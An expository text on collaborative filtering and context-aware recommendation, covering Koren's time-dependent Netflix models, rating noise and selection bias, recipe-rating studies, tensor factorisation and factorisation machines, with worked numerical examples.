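The model so far treats a rating from 2000 and one from 2005 alike. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, first tried giving old ratings less weight. The predictions improved as he made this reduction smaller, and they were best when old and new ratings had equal weight. People's tastes did change, but old ratings still held information about lasting preferences and how films were related, and each person had too few ratings to waste any.

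Koren kept all the ratings and let parts of the formula depend on the date t instead:

prediction at t = μ + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i · p_u(t).

A film's popularity, b_i(t), can change when, for example, one of its actors appears in a new film. Koren expected popularity to change slowly, so he divided the data into 30 periods of about ten weeks and gave each film a separate adjustment for each period.

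A rater's generosity, b_u(t), needs finer treatment. Someone who used to give an average film 4 stars may now give it 3, and may also have an unusually generous day. Koren used

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u dev_u(t) + b_u,t,

where b_u is the stable part, α_u is the person's rate of drift, and b_u,t is a separate adjustment for each day on which the person rated anything. The function dev_u(t) takes the number of days between t and the average date of the person's ratings, raises it to the power 0.4, and makes it negative for earlier dates. This makes the drift level off. After 32 days dev_u is 4, and after 1,024 days it is only 16. For someone with α_u = −0.03, the expected rating falls by 0.12 stars after a month and by 0.48 after nearly three years.

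The rater's vector, p_u(t), changes in the same way, with a stable part, a drift and a daily adjustment for every factor. The model can therefore represent a fan of psychological thrillers becoming a fan of crime dramas. Koren kept the film's vector, q_i, fixed over time, reasoning that items, unlike people, do not change. This is sensible for a DVD, which is the same whenever someone plays it, but it would fail for a column headed "salmon", because salmon can differ from one serving to the next.

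In a model with only the bias terms, accounting for slow changes in films and raters reduced the RMSE from 0.9799 to 0.9731, and adding daily adjustments reduced it to 0.9605. Letting the spread of each person's ratings vary as well reduced it to 0.9555. The next table gives the errors for the full model. Its middle row adds information about which films each person chose to rate, and its bottom row also includes changes over time.

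| Model | 10 factors | 50 factors | 200 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.9140 | 0.9046 | 0.9009 |
| With choice of films | 0.9131 | 0.8952 | 0.8911 |
| With changes over time | 0.8971 | 0.8824 | 0.8799 |

At 200 factors, modelling time reduced the error by 0.0112, or about 1.3%. This was a larger reduction than the choice of films had given. The time-dependent model with 10 factors also had a lower error than the basic model with 200. Charles Elkan, a judge of the contest, told Communications of the ACM that Koren's paper was the first to give a good mathematical model of such effects.

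The daily adjustments help the model interpret past ratings, although it has to set them to zero when predicting ratings on a new day. If Joe gave six films high marks on one cheerful evening, the model can attribute the high marks to the evening instead of concluding that he loves all six. Koren suggested several possible causes for these daily shifts, including mood, the influence of one rating on the next, and a different member of the household using the account. The model removes part of the effect of this hidden context without identifying the cause.

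It can do this only when the context affects all of the day's ratings in a similar way and the person has rated several items that day. A person may like salmon at dinner but not at breakfast, and porridge at breakfast but not at dinner, and one number for the day cannot represent both preferences. The Netflix records also gave only the date of each rating, not the hour or the date of viewing. Koren looked for weekly and seasonal patterns but found none that helped much with films. When hungry and full people rated menus, researchers recorded the context and added it as a further dimension of the matrix.

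Daily shifts also weaken pairing, because it cancels the day's mood only if both ratings come from the same day. A company can also shift the whole scale at once. In early 2004 the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to over 3.6. One of Koren's hypotheses was that Netflix had got better at matching people with films they would like, since Cinematch's suggestions drove 60% of rentals. Another was that the wording beside the stars had changed, perhaps from "superb movie" to "loved it" for 5 stars, which would make a 5 easier to give. If the wording was responsible, pairing a rating from 2003 with one from 2005 would favour the newer one even if the person liked both films equally.

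### Asking the same person twice

Amatriain and colleagues found in 2009 that people contradict themselves when asked to rate the same films again. This inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose each rating is a person's stable opinion plus a random error with variance v, and that the errors on two occasions are independent. The difference between the two ratings then has variance 2v. Even a model that predicted the stable opinion exactly would have a mean squared error of v.

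For example, suppose that when people rate a film again, they change their rating by one star half of the time and otherwise repeat it. The mean squared difference between the two ratings is 0.5, so v is 0.25 and no model can have an RMSE below 0.5. This noise would account for about a third of the winning blend's mean squared error. The real value of v can't be calculated from the contest data, because it includes at most one rating of each film by each person.

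Random errors matter more when a developer turns ratings into preference labels, because each label depends on two ratings, each with its own error. If Joe's stable opinions of two responses differ by half a star and v is 0.25, the difference between his ratings has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the errors follow a bell curve and we ignore rounding to whole stars, his ratings will put about 24% of such pairs in the wrong order.

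The calculation counts every change in a rating as an error, even when there is a good reason for it. Someone may consistently give salmon a 2 at breakfast and a 5 at dinner, but without a record of the meal, the formula gives v = 4.5. The calculation can also underestimate error. Someone who rates the same item twice an hour apart is in the same mood both times and may remember the first rating, so the two ratings can agree closely even if next month's would be different.

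### Ratings that people choose to give

Koren and Bell note that people deliberately choose which films to rate, and they turn this into evidence. Their extended model, SVD++, gives each film j a second vector, y_j, which describes what rating that film at all suggests about a person's taste. It replaces the rater's vector with

p_u + (1/√n) Σ y_j,

where n is the number of films the person has rated and the sum runs over those films. The number of stars does not enter the added term. Someone who rates ten horror films is probably interested in horror, even if the ratings are mixed. This was the "choice of films" in the table above, and it reduced the RMSE from 0.9009 to 0.8911 at 200 factors. If people picked films without regard to taste, the list would not have helped.

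SVD++ learns from which films people chose to rate, but it does not correct for the resulting selection bias. Netflix tested every model on ratings that customers had chosen to give, so an RMSE of 0.8554 measures accuracy on films that people decided to watch and rate. Accuracy may be far worse on the films they avoided. Testing this requires ratings of items that people did not pick, such as the randomly chosen songs that Marlin and colleagues used.

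Inverse propensity weighting is a common correction. A propensity is the chance that a given rating ends up in the data, and the method divides each rating's weight by it. Suppose 100 people see a film, and 50 would give it 5 stars while the other 50 would give it 2, so the true average is 3.5. The fans rate it with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. The data will then contain about 40 fives and 10 twos, with an average of 4.4. Weighting each five by 1/0.8 makes the 40 count as 50, and weighting each two by 1/0.2 makes the 10 count as 50, which brings the average back to 3.5. To train a latent-factor model this way, the developer divides each squared error in the loss by that rating's propensity.

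The correction assumes that the developer knows the propensities, or can estimate them from recorded information that captures everything linking a person's opinion to the decision to rate. If the developer knows only that half of the viewers rated the film, every rating gets a weight of 2 and the average stays at 4.4. The developer can estimate the missing propensities from a random sample of viewers. If the sample shows that half of all viewers would give 5 stars, while 80% of the volunteered ratings are fives, then the propensity of a five is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.8. Without such a sample, the developer can't tell from volunteered ratings, however many there are, whether the other viewers disliked the film or just forgot to rate it.

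Every propensity must also be above zero. If Anna never rates anything at breakfast, her breakfast ratings have a propensity of zero, and reweighting her dinner ratings can't show what she thinks of salmon in the morning. Very small propensities cause problems too. A rating with a propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 ratings, so one careless click can outweigh dozens of careful ratings.

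## Recipe ratings: preparation and quantity

Recipes are more complicated than films because each one combines ingredients that also appear in other recipes, cooked differently and in different amounts. If someone liked a salmon salad, a website can store the rating for that salad alone or also count it as evidence of how much the person likes salmon, lettuce and lemon. With evidence about ingredients, the website can predict ratings for recipes that nobody has rated, but it needs a rule for turning recipe ratings into ingredient ratings and back.

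In their 2010 study, Freyne and Berkovsky tested a simple rule using 136 recipes from a diet book. The recipes used 337 different foods in total, with about ten in each recipe. Over three weeks, 183 people gave 8,701 ratings on a five-point scale from "hate" to "love".

### From a dish to its ingredients and back

Under this rule, a person's score for a food is the average of their ratings of the recipes that contain it. The predicted rating of a new recipe is the average of its foods' scores. Every food counts equally, so a pinch of pepper affects the prediction as much as a salmon fillet. The rule also ignores cooking methods and how well the foods go together.

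Suppose Dan has rated three recipes.

| Recipe | Foods | Dan's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Smoked salmon sandwich | salmon, bread | 5 |
| Grilled salmon with rice | salmon, rice | 1 |
| Chicken with rice | chicken, rice | 3 |

His score for salmon is (5 + 1)/2, or 3, and his score for rice is (1 + 3)/2, or 2. Bread gets 5 and chicken gets 3. The predicted rating for a chicken sandwich, which he has never rated, is therefore (3 + 5)/2, or 4.

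The rule also predicts a 4 for a grilled salmon sandwich and a 2.5 for smoked salmon with rice. If Dan dislikes grilled salmon, these predictions are in the wrong order. The rule can't represent a dislike of one preparation, so it counted the 1 against both salmon and rice.

Freyne and Berkovsky recognised that averaging mixed ratings was crude. They suggested that a food in both a liked and a disliked recipe might keep only its good rating, since it probably didn't cause the dislike. For Dan, this would raise both salmon's score and the prediction for the grilled salmon sandwich to 5. But salmon did cause Dan's dislike, because he dislikes it when it's grilled.

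*Recipe recommendation using ingredient networks* (2011) models combinations of ingredients, including how likely they are to appear together and whether one can replace another. This could help a website learn that salmon goes with lemon, but two recipes with the same ingredients can still differ in preparation.

### Asking about dishes or about foods

Freyne and Berkovsky also compared asking people to rate recipes with asking them to rate individual foods. They randomly assigned each person to start with 20 recipes or 30 foods, and later requests depended on the same assignment, so different people supplied the two kinds of rating. To test each strategy, they hid one rating at a time and tried to predict it from the rest.

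Some strategies filled in missing food scores from similar raters' scores, using a neighbour formula like GroupLens's. The table gives each strategy's normalised average error and the share of cases in which it could make a prediction.

| People rated | Strategy | Average error | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods | Average the food ratings | 0.24 | 13% |
| Foods | Fill in missing foods, then average | 0.26 | 16% |
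| Recipes | Plain collaborative filtering | above 0.26 | 96% |
| Recipes | Infer food scores, then average | below 0.2 | 100% |
| Recipes | Infer food scores, fill in missing ones, then average | below 0.2 | 100% |

Food scores inferred from recipes gave errors about 25% lower than direct ratings of foods. Preparation could be part of the reason. Someone asked about onions may picture a raw slice, while the recipes mostly contain cooked onions. A score inferred from recipes at least reflects how those recipes use onions.

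The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. The direct food ratings produced so few predictions that the errors cover different sets of recipes, even though random assignment should have made the two groups of people similar. Also, people who rated only foods would have had no recipe ratings to test predictions against, and Freyne and Berkovsky do not explain how they dealt with this.

Plain collaborative filtering was the weakest personalised strategy. The researchers attribute this to a recipe matrix that was only 17% full. Their formula may also have contributed, because it averages the neighbours' raw ratings, whereas GroupLens averaged their deviations from each neighbour's mean. Filling in missing food scores made little difference to the recipe strategies. In half the cases the neighbours could supply none of the missing scores, and in another 7% there was nothing to fill in.

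The published error for random guessing is 3.88, and nothing in the study explains why it is so much larger than the others. If "normalised" has its usual meaning, division by the range of the scale, no error can exceed 1. A misplaced decimal point is one possible explanation. Whole-number guesses spread evenly from 1 to 5 would miss by about 1.5 points on average, judging by the published breakdown of the ratings, and that is 0.38 of the four-point range. (The breakdown has a problem of its own, as it adds up to 7,801 ratings instead of 8,701.)

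Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. By the same arithmetic, always answering "dislike" would give an error of about 0.23, slightly better than the strategies based on direct food ratings. Only the scores inferred from recipes seem to have done better than that.

### What larger datasets changed

*Recommending food* (Freyne and Berkovsky, 2010) repeated the comparison with 43,000 ratings from 512 people. Breaking recipes into ingredients again performed best overall. *Evaluating Recommender Systems for Supportive Technologies* (Freyne and Berkovsky, 2013) used 101,557 ratings of 343 recipes by 917 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. This time, the ingredient method's average error was only 0.05 lower than collaborative filtering's.

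The best strategy in that dataset, which combined the two methods, missed by 1.18 points on average. This is only slightly better than answering "a little" (a 4 out of 5) every time, which would have missed by 1.19, calculated from the rating counts in *Rating Bias and Preference Acquisition* (Freyne, Berkovsky and Smith, 2013). The combined strategies also did worse than the simpler ones at choosing a short list of recipes, which matters more to someone planning meals.

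Freyne and colleagues had more success when they fitted a separate model to each person. The average error was 1.175 with a single model for everyone and 0.977 with the personal models. Each personal model could use different features, such as the ingredients, the cuisine or the number of cooking steps. Part of the gain may come just from learning how generously each person rated recipes. The features did not include the cooking method.

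Collaborative filtering can overtake ingredient methods when it has enough data. In *An Evaluation of Recommendation Algorithms for Online Recipe Portals*, Trattner and Elsweiler (2019) drew random samples of users from the website Allrecipes. Collaborative filtering needed about 637 people to do better than methods that used the recipes' contents, but only 13 when the people were very active users. They suggest that collaborative filtering did worse in earlier work, such as the first study with 183 people, because the datasets were small. That explanation fits less well with the study of 917 workers, where the ingredient method still had a slightly lower error.

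### Rating a recipe for tomorrow

*You Are What You Eat* (Harvey, Ludwig and Elsweiler, 2013) recorded some of the circumstances that the earlier studies had left out. Its website showed people a random recipe from a pool of 912 and asked them to rate it for a particular meal the next day, for example "Please rate this recipe as a breakfast for tomorrow." Over nine months, 124 people gave 4,472 ratings, which covered about 4% of the possible pairs of person and recipe. Half of the people gave seven ratings or fewer.

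People could also explain a rating by ticking reasons on a list, which the researchers had drawn up after interviewing 11 people as they rated recipes. The most common reasons for a low rating were a disliked ingredient, an unappealing combination of ingredients, and too long a preparation time. Common reasons for a high rating included quick or easy preparation, the type of dish, and novelty. Preparation therefore affected ratings in a second way, because a dish can taste good and still take too long to make on a weekday.

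Harvey and colleagues then fitted linear models to see which factors were related to the ratings. In the final model, 17 factors were statistically significant, and particular ingredients, combinations of ingredients and the presence of meat had especially strong effects. Together, the 17 factors explained only about a third of the variation, even though everyone had a specific meal in mind.

To predict new ratings, the researchers kept separate profiles of the ingredients each person liked and disliked. Recipes rated 4 or 5 contributed to the liked profile and recipes rated 1 or 2 to the disliked profile, with 5s and 1s counting double. This avoids a flaw in methods that weight each ingredient by its rating. In those methods, even a rating of 1 adds a little positive weight, so a hated ingredient scores higher than an untried one. The next version used singular value decomposition to find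 ingredients that tend to appear together. The researchers then added adjustments for fat and calories, and finally bias terms for raters and recipes.

The last column below compares each model's squared error with that of the overall mean, as in the Netflix calculation.

| Model | RMSE | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.383 | 0% |
| Similar raters | 1.379 | under 1% |
| Earlier ingredient method by Freyne's group | 1.347 | 5% |
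| Liked and disliked ingredients | 1.308 | 11% |
| With related ingredients | 1.296 | 12% |
| With fat and calories | 1.289 | 13% |
| With rater and recipe biases | 1.256 | 18% |

The neighbour method did barely better than the overall mean, which is unsurprising because few people had rated the same recipes. Even the best model explained less than half as much of the variation as the personalised Netflix models, which had about 22,000 times as many ratings. Recipe ratings may also be inherently harder to predict, but these figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

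The study also cannot show how much naming the meal helped, because every rater saw a named meal. The website used each recipe's category to decide which meal to name, so breakfast and dinner ratings mostly came from different dishes. None of the prediction models used the meal as an input. A direct test would randomly assign people to rate the same recipe for breakfast, for dinner, or with no meal mentioned. If the ratings differed, the website could check whether recording the meal improved its predictions.

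### How preparation can reverse a ranking

Suppose everyone gives smoked salmon a 5, grilled salmon a 1, and chicken a 3 however the cook prepares it. A website has one column for salmon and one for chicken. If p is the share of salmon ratings that refer to smoked salmon, the average for salmon is

5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

If three quarters of the salmon ratings are for smoked salmon, the average is 4 and salmon ranks above chicken. If only one quarter are for smoked salmon, the average is 2 and salmon ranks below chicken. People's tastes are the same in both cases. The website might have added barbecue recipes, which brought in more ratings of grilled salmon.

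Collecting more ratings with the same mix would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of 4 or 2 more precise. If the website learned mostly from ratings of smoked salmon and then advised a restaurant that only grills, it would recommend grilled salmon, which every diner rates 1, over a dish they rate 3.

Preference labels have the same weakness. People always choose smoked salmon over chicken and chicken over grilled salmon, so the share of choices for salmon is p, the fraction of the salmon that is smoked. In a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices, salmon's score minus chicken's would be ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 1.10 when three quarters of the salmon is smoked and −1.10 when one quarter is, so the ranking reverses here too.

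Ratings and labels can rank dishes differently for the same mixture of smoked and grilled salmon. If everyone's rating of grilled salmon is raised to 2 and 40% of the salmon is smoked, salmon's average rating is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, which is higher than chicken's. But people still prefer chicken to grilled salmon, so 60% of the labels favour chicken. The results differ because the average reflects how much people like each dish, while a label records only which one they prefer. A cook who is about to grill the fish can't rely on either result, because both combine grilled and smoked salmon.

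Recording the preparation solves the problem only if the model can represent how it affects the ratings. A simple model gives each food a score and adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each cooking method. This works if, for example, smoking raises someone's rating of every food by the same amount. But if someone gives smoked salmon and grilled chicken a 5, and grilled salmon and smoked chicken a 1, then salmon, chicken, smoking and grilling all have an average of 3, so the model predicts 3 for all four dishes. To fit these ratings, it needs a separate term for each combination of food and method, known as an interaction term.

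### Too little and too much

The equal-weights rule also ignores quantity. Suppose a recipe has ten foods, and Dan's score is 1 for salmon and 4 for each other food. The rule predicts (1 + 9 × 4)/10, or 3.7, even if salmon makes up most of the plate. Harvey's raters often gave a single disliked ingredient as the reason for a low score, which suggests that nine acceptable foods do not always make up for one bad one.

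A developer could give larger amounts more influence. The simplest version makes the score linear in the quantity q:

score = a + bq.

If b is positive, more is always better, and if b is negative, more is always worse. People often don't respond to food this way. Soup without salt is bland, a little salt improves it, and a lot ruins it. A quadratic term allows the score to rise and then fall:

score = a + bq − cq², with b and c positive.

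The score is highest at q = b/(2c). With made-up values of a = 1, b = 4 and c = 1 for a bowl of soup, the best amount of salt is 4/2, or 2 grams.

| Salt (grams) | Actual liking | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

The best straight line through these points is flat, so a linear model would predict the same rating for any amount of salt. The result is worse if people have only rated soups with 0, 1 or 2 grams. The best line then rises by 2 points per gram and predicts a rating of 9.3 for a soup with 4 grams, which people would rate 1. A system that searched for the recipe with the highest predicted rating would keep adding salt.

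A reward model can make a similar mistake about the length of a chatbot's answers if people like more detail only up to a point. Most reward models are neural networks, which can represent curves as well as straight lines. They still need ratings of answers that are too long, because examples from the rising part of a curve do not reliably show where it starts to fall.

The best amount also varies between people. If Dan likes soup best with 1 gram of salt and Eve likes it best with 3, and their ratings fall equally fast on either side, the average of their curves is highest at 2 grams, so a pooled model would select that amount. With the same curve shape as above, each would rate that soup 4, but would rate soup with their preferred amount of salt 5.

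The two recipe studies provide little direct evidence about this curve, since neither asked people to taste the same dish with different amounts of one ingredient. The nearest evidence comes from Harvey's study, in which people who had ever ticked a health reason gave lower ratings to recipes with more fat or calories. The others, if anything, rated such recipes slightly higher, but this effect was not statistically significant. Fitting a single slope for everyone would have hidden this difference between the groups.

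For their prediction models, Harvey and colleagues sorted recipes into 20 bins by fat content and 20 by calories, and estimated a separate adjustment for each bin. Bins can capture ratings that rise and then fall without a quadratic formula, but each bin needs enough ratings. Adding these adjustments lowered the RMSE only from 1.296 to 1.289, not a significant improvement. The bins also describe the whole recipe, so they cannot distinguish a large portion of salmon from a small portion in a rich sauce.

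### The case for ignoring preparation

Splitting foods by preparation leaves much less data for each prediction. In Freyne and Berkovsky's collection, the average food appeared in about four recipes. If a developer distinguished five cooking methods, there would be less than one recipe, on average, for each combination of food and method. Most people had rated only a fraction of those recipes, so a website would often have no rating of grilled salmon from a given person.

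Whether pooling is worth it depends on how much preparation matters and how noisy the ratings are. Suppose Dan has rated smoked and grilled salmon n times each, and his ratings contain independent random errors with variance v. If the website estimates his opinion of smoked salmon from the smoked ratings alone, the expected squared error is v/n. If it pools all 2n ratings, random errors contribute only v/(2n). But the estimate is now also wrong by half the real difference d between the two preparations, which adds d²/4. Pooling is better when

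d² < 2v/n.

With v = 1 and one rating of each, pooling is better if the real difference is under 1.41 points. With ten ratings of each, the limit falls to 0.45 points. A small recipe site can therefore sensibly ignore preparation for most foods. But for someone who gives smoked salmon a 5 and grilled salmon a 1, the expected squared error is 4.5 with pooling and 1 without it, even with only one rating of each.

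The published results fit this picture reasonably well. Freyne and Berkovsky's ingredient averages ignored preparation, but they could predict a rating for every recipe and were more accurate than collaborative filtering. The gains were modest. In Harvey's data, the earlier ingredient method had an RMSE only 2.6% lower than the overall mean's, which was not a significant difference. The models with separate profiles for liked and disliked ingredients did improve significantly on the mean, also without information about cooking.

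Trattner and Elsweiler compared how well different parts of a recipe predict which recipes a person will go on to rate. They measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a recipe the person later rated above one they did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The cooking directions scored 0.573, almost the same as the ingredients at 0.572. Combining these with the titles, pictures and other information raised the score to only 0.588. Directions normally name the ingredients as well as the cooking method, so it is unclear from these scores how much the cooking method itself adds.

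The test also measured which recipes people chose to rate and ignored how many stars they gave. About 95% of ratings on Allrecipes were five stars, which left too little variation to learn much from the scores. If someone grilled salmon once, hated it and never rated it, the data would not show their dislike.

A developer can combine pooled and separate ratings by using the correction that Koren and Bell applied to films with few ratings. The website can start from a person's overall score for salmon, then add an adjustment for smoked salmon based on how far the smoked ratings differ from that score. With a constant of 5 instead of Koren and Bell's 25, one smoked rating that is 2 points above the overall score adds 0.33, and twenty such ratings add 1.6. The prediction stays close to the pooled score until there is good evidence that preparation matters to that person. The website needs to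 store the cooking method with each rating.

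## Menus rated hungry and full: recording the context

A recipe site can get the cooking method from the recipe, but it has to ask users how hungry they are. Between 2008 and 2010, a group of Japanese researchers, including Chihiro Ono of the telecoms company KDDI and Hideki Asoh of the research institute AIST, studied food preferences by having people rate menus at several levels of hunger. Some people were that hungry when they answered, and others only imagined it.

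### Felt and imagined hunger

Researchers use imagined hunger because real hunger is hard to study. They have to find people who are hungry at the right moment, or keep them from eating. In *Context-Aware Users' Preference Models by Integrating Real and Supposed Situation Data* (2008), Ono, Takishima and colleagues explain that researchers usually collect either a little data in the real situation or a lot from people who pretend to be in it. A model trained on the small set is likely to be inaccurate, while the large set may contain answers that the same people would not give in the real situation. People using Harvey's website also had to imagine the situation when they were asked to rate a recipe as tomorrow's breakfast.

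Ono's group combined a small amount of real data on food preferences with a large amount of imagined data, and reported that this significantly improved the model's precision. A year later, in *Context-Aware Preference Model Based on a Study of Difference* (Ono, Takishima and colleagues, 2009), they asked people the same question in real and imagined situations. They used the pairs of answers to build a "difference model", which helped them improve their preference model. Asoh, Motomura and Ono (2010) then used internet surveys to analyse the gap between real and imagined preferences for menus. A difference model can only help if this gap is fairly regular, so its success suggests that people misjudge what they would prefer when hungry in somewhat predictable ways.

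A simplified calculation shows why combining real and imagined ratings works. Suppose a noodle bar wants to know how hungry people rate ramen, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average rating from ten hungry people has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1/√10, or 0.32. The average from a thousand people who imagine being hungry has a standard error of only 0.03, but it may be biased. The noodle bar can also ask the ten hungry people to imagine being hungry on a day when they are full. If the gap between each person's answers (real rating minus imagined rating) has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gap has a standard error of 0.16. Adding the average gap to the thousand people's average gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.16, half that of the ten real ratings alone.

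The benefit depends on how strongly the two answers are correlated. If both have the same spread, the correlation has to exceed 0.5, or the noodle bar would do better to use only the ten real ratings. A correction measured on ramen may also be wrong for salad, since people could overestimate their appetite for one and underestimate it for the other.

### Filtering ratings or adjusting predictions

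*Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues, 2011) surveys several ways to use recorded context. The most direct is to discard every rating from a different context and run ordinary collaborative filtering on the rest. To suggest a dish to a hungry person, the system would use only ratings people gave while hungry. GroupLens similarly kept a separate matrix for each newsgroup.

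Recording the context makes the matrix much emptier. Four preparations, three quantities and three times of day make 36 contexts. A matrix of 1,000 raters and 100 foods would grow from 100,000 cells to 3.6 million, and if people gave no more ratings than before, a matrix that had been 4% full would be 0.11% full. The average person in Harvey's study gave 36 ratings in nine months, or one per context. Similar raters would be even harder to find, because if two people had each rated the same 50 foods, each time in a randomly chosen context, their contexts would match for only 1.4 of those foods on average.

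Zheng, Burke and Mobasher loosen the filter to deal with this in *Recommendation with Differential Context Weighting*. Their earlier method used different parts of the context at different steps of the calculation. For example, a system might ignore the time of day when it looks for people with similar tastes, but require the same preparation when it averages their ratings. The newer method gives the parts of the context different weights. With made-up weights of 0.6 for preparation, 0.3 for time and 0.1 for quantity, a rating would count as 0.9 of a full rating if only the quantity differed, and as 0.4 if only the preparation did.

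A developer can instead leave the original system alone and adjust its predictions afterwards. If people rate salmon 1.5 points lower at breakfast than overall, the developer subtracts 1.5 from Anna's predicted 4.5 to get 3. This needs only one number for each food and meal, and it works with any recommender. But it lowers the prediction equally for someone who loves salmon in the morning. It also can't repair errors in the original prediction, such as treating Cara as Anna's opposite when their ratings differ only because they ate at different meals.

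### Adding a dimension to the matrix

The remaining option is to make context part of the model. Adding a layer to the rating matrix for each context turns it into a three-dimensional block of numbers, or tensor. Tensor factorisation learns a vector for each context as well as for each rater and item. In its simplest form, the prediction for rater u, item i and context k is

prediction = μ + Σ p_uf q_if c_kf,

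where the sum runs over the factors f, and c_k is the context's vector.

Suppose Dan likes salmon at breakfast and porridge at dinner, while Eve likes them the other way round.

| | Salmon, breakfast | Salmon, dinner | Porridge, breakfast | Porridge, dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Eve | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A single factor fits all eight ratings. Let μ be 3, and give Dan the value 2, Eve −2, salmon and breakfast 1, and porridge and dinner −1. The model predicts that Dan will rate salmon 3 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 5 at breakfast and 3 + 2 × 1 × (−1) = 1 at dinner. A model without context would predict 3 for all eight ratings.

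Multiverse Recommendation, which Karatzoglou and colleagues published in 2010, uses a more flexible form known as Tucker factorisation:

prediction = Σ S_abc p_ua q_ib c_kc,

where the sum runs over every combination of a rater factor a, an item factor b and a context factor c. The array S holds a learned weight for each combination. This lets the model connect, say, a rater's liking for rich food with how filling a dish is and how hungry the rater is. The price is the size of S, which gains a dimension with every context variable. With ten factors for each of rater, item, preparation, quantity and time, S has 10⁵, or 100,000, weights, and recording hunger as well would raise this to a million. There are many compromises between the two forms, and *Weighted Tensor Decompositions for Context-aware Collaborative Filtering* (2023) compares such methods by their complexity, scalability and capacity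 to represent different patterns.

### Factorisation machines

Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, avoided the large array by modelling interactions between pairs. A factorisation machine describes each rating with a long list of features x. For a rating of salmon by Dan at breakfast, the features for Dan, salmon and breakfast are 1 and all the others are 0. Each feature has a weight w and a vector v, and the model predicts

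prediction = w₀ + Σ w_i x_i + Σ (v_i · v_j) x_i x_j,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of features. If the only features are raters and items, this is the same as the Netflix formula. The constant w₀ is the overall mean, the weights are the bias terms, and the only pair left is the rater's vector times the item's. Recording one context adds three terms:

prediction = μ + b_u + b_i + b_c + p_u · q_i + p_u · v_c + q_i · v_c.

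The new terms represent how generously people rate in that context, how generously this rater rates in it, and how well the item suits it.

The sum over pairs can be calculated without multiplying each pair separately, which would take too long with many features. For each factor, the sum equals half the difference between the square of the total and the sum of the squares. If three active features have the values 1, 2 and 3 on a factor, their pairs give 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 11, and the formula gives (6² − 14)/2 = 11. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of context variables. Features can also be numbers, such as hunger on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction then changes linearly with hunger unless the developer adds a squared term or splits the scale into bins.

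In *Fast context-aware recommendations with factorization machines*, Rendle, Gantner and colleagues (2011) compared factorisation machines with Multiverse Recommendation. They described Multiverse Recommendation as the most accurate method for context-aware rating prediction until then, but noted that its complexity grows exponentially with the number of context variables and that it accepts only categorical ones. Factorisation machines were more accurate and ran faster.

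This is a little surprising, because a factorisation machine of this kind cannot fit Dan's and Eve's ratings. Dan's salmon ratings average 3, as do his breakfast ratings and the two people's ratings of salmon at breakfast. The same is true of every other pair, so the model would predict 3 in all eight cases. Its win despite this suggests that such personal reversals were rare in the test data, or that there were too few ratings to learn them.

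The formula also shows what happens to context when a developer turns ratings into preference labels. If one person rates items A and B in the same context, subtracting the two predictions leaves

b_A − b_B + (p_u + v_c) · (q_A − q_B).

The rater's generosity and any general effect of hunger on the scores have cancelled. The only remaining effect of context is to shift every rater's taste vector by the same v_c. If hunger just made all food more attractive, it would not change which dish people chose.

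*Hunger induced changes in food choice*, a 2010 study, tested choices of this kind by having hungry and full people choose repeatedly between two snacks. The snacks differed in whether the person liked the taste, whether the portion was large or very small, and whether it was available at once or after a long delay. The researchers used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each feature contributed to people's choices. A uniform rise in appetite can't explain the change in choices that the title reports, so hunger must have altered how much some of these features mattered relative to others. A system that recorded which snack each person chose, but not whether they were hungry, couldn't learn this, even though each comparison took place at one sitting.

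### When shared information misleads

Factorisation reduces how many numbers are needed for the 36 contexts by learning about preparations, quantities and times instead of each combination of them. Storing a separate adjustment for each of 100 foods in each context would take 3,600 numbers. A factorisation machine with ten factors needs one weight and one ten-number vector for each of the four preparations, three quantities and three times, which adds up to 110 numbers. A rating of grilled salmon at dinner improves the vectors for salmon, grilling and dinner, which also affect predictions for other combinations.

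Suppose the model has learned the vector (1, 0.5) for salmon and (−1, −1) for grilling. Their dot product is −1.5, so the model lowers its predictions for grilled salmon by 1.5 points. Nobody has rated grilled trout, but the model has learned the vector (0.9, 0.5) for trout from other ratings, so it lowers its predictions for grilled trout by 1.4. This is a sensible guess if trout and salmon respond to grilling in the same way. If people love grilled trout, the predictions will be wrong, and the model may never recommend the dish often enough to collect ratings that reveal the error. Even a few high ratings may not correct it, because the model would have to change the vector for trout or for grilling. That would make other, accurate predictions worse, and regularisation discourages large changes to fit a few ratings.

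A similar problem arises when one set of weights has to cover several of a person's purposes. Liu and Dzyabura (2017), in *Capturing Heterogeneity Among Consumers with Multi-taste Preferences*, give the example of someone who cooks healthy meals with little butter but also throws dinner parties, where she wants dishes that most people like. They studied which recipes people saved on a website and found four tastes in the population, with most people having two or three. Butter counted in favour of a recipe in some tastes and against it in others, but models that allowed each person only one taste gave it a weight near zero.

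Liu and Dzyabura's model scores a recipe separately for each of a person's tastes and uses the highest score. If butter adds 2 points to a dish's score as party food and subtracts 2 from its score as healthy food, the model can still rate a buttery dish highly because it ignores the lower score. The model therefore fitted the recipe choices better, without any record of the occasion. But the highest score only predicts that the person will want to save the recipe, and cannot show whether she is planning a party tonight.

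### Before and after the meal

Liking can also change within hours. In 1981, Rolls and colleagues described how people like a food less when they have just eaten it. Suppose Dan has salmon for dinner. He would rate it 5 before the meal and 3 right after, and the drop then halves every hour, so after three hours his rating would be back to 4.75. His rating for chicken, which he hasn't eaten, stays at 4 throughout. An app that asks for ratings right after dinner would rank chicken above salmon, although he would choose salmon both before the meal and later that evening.

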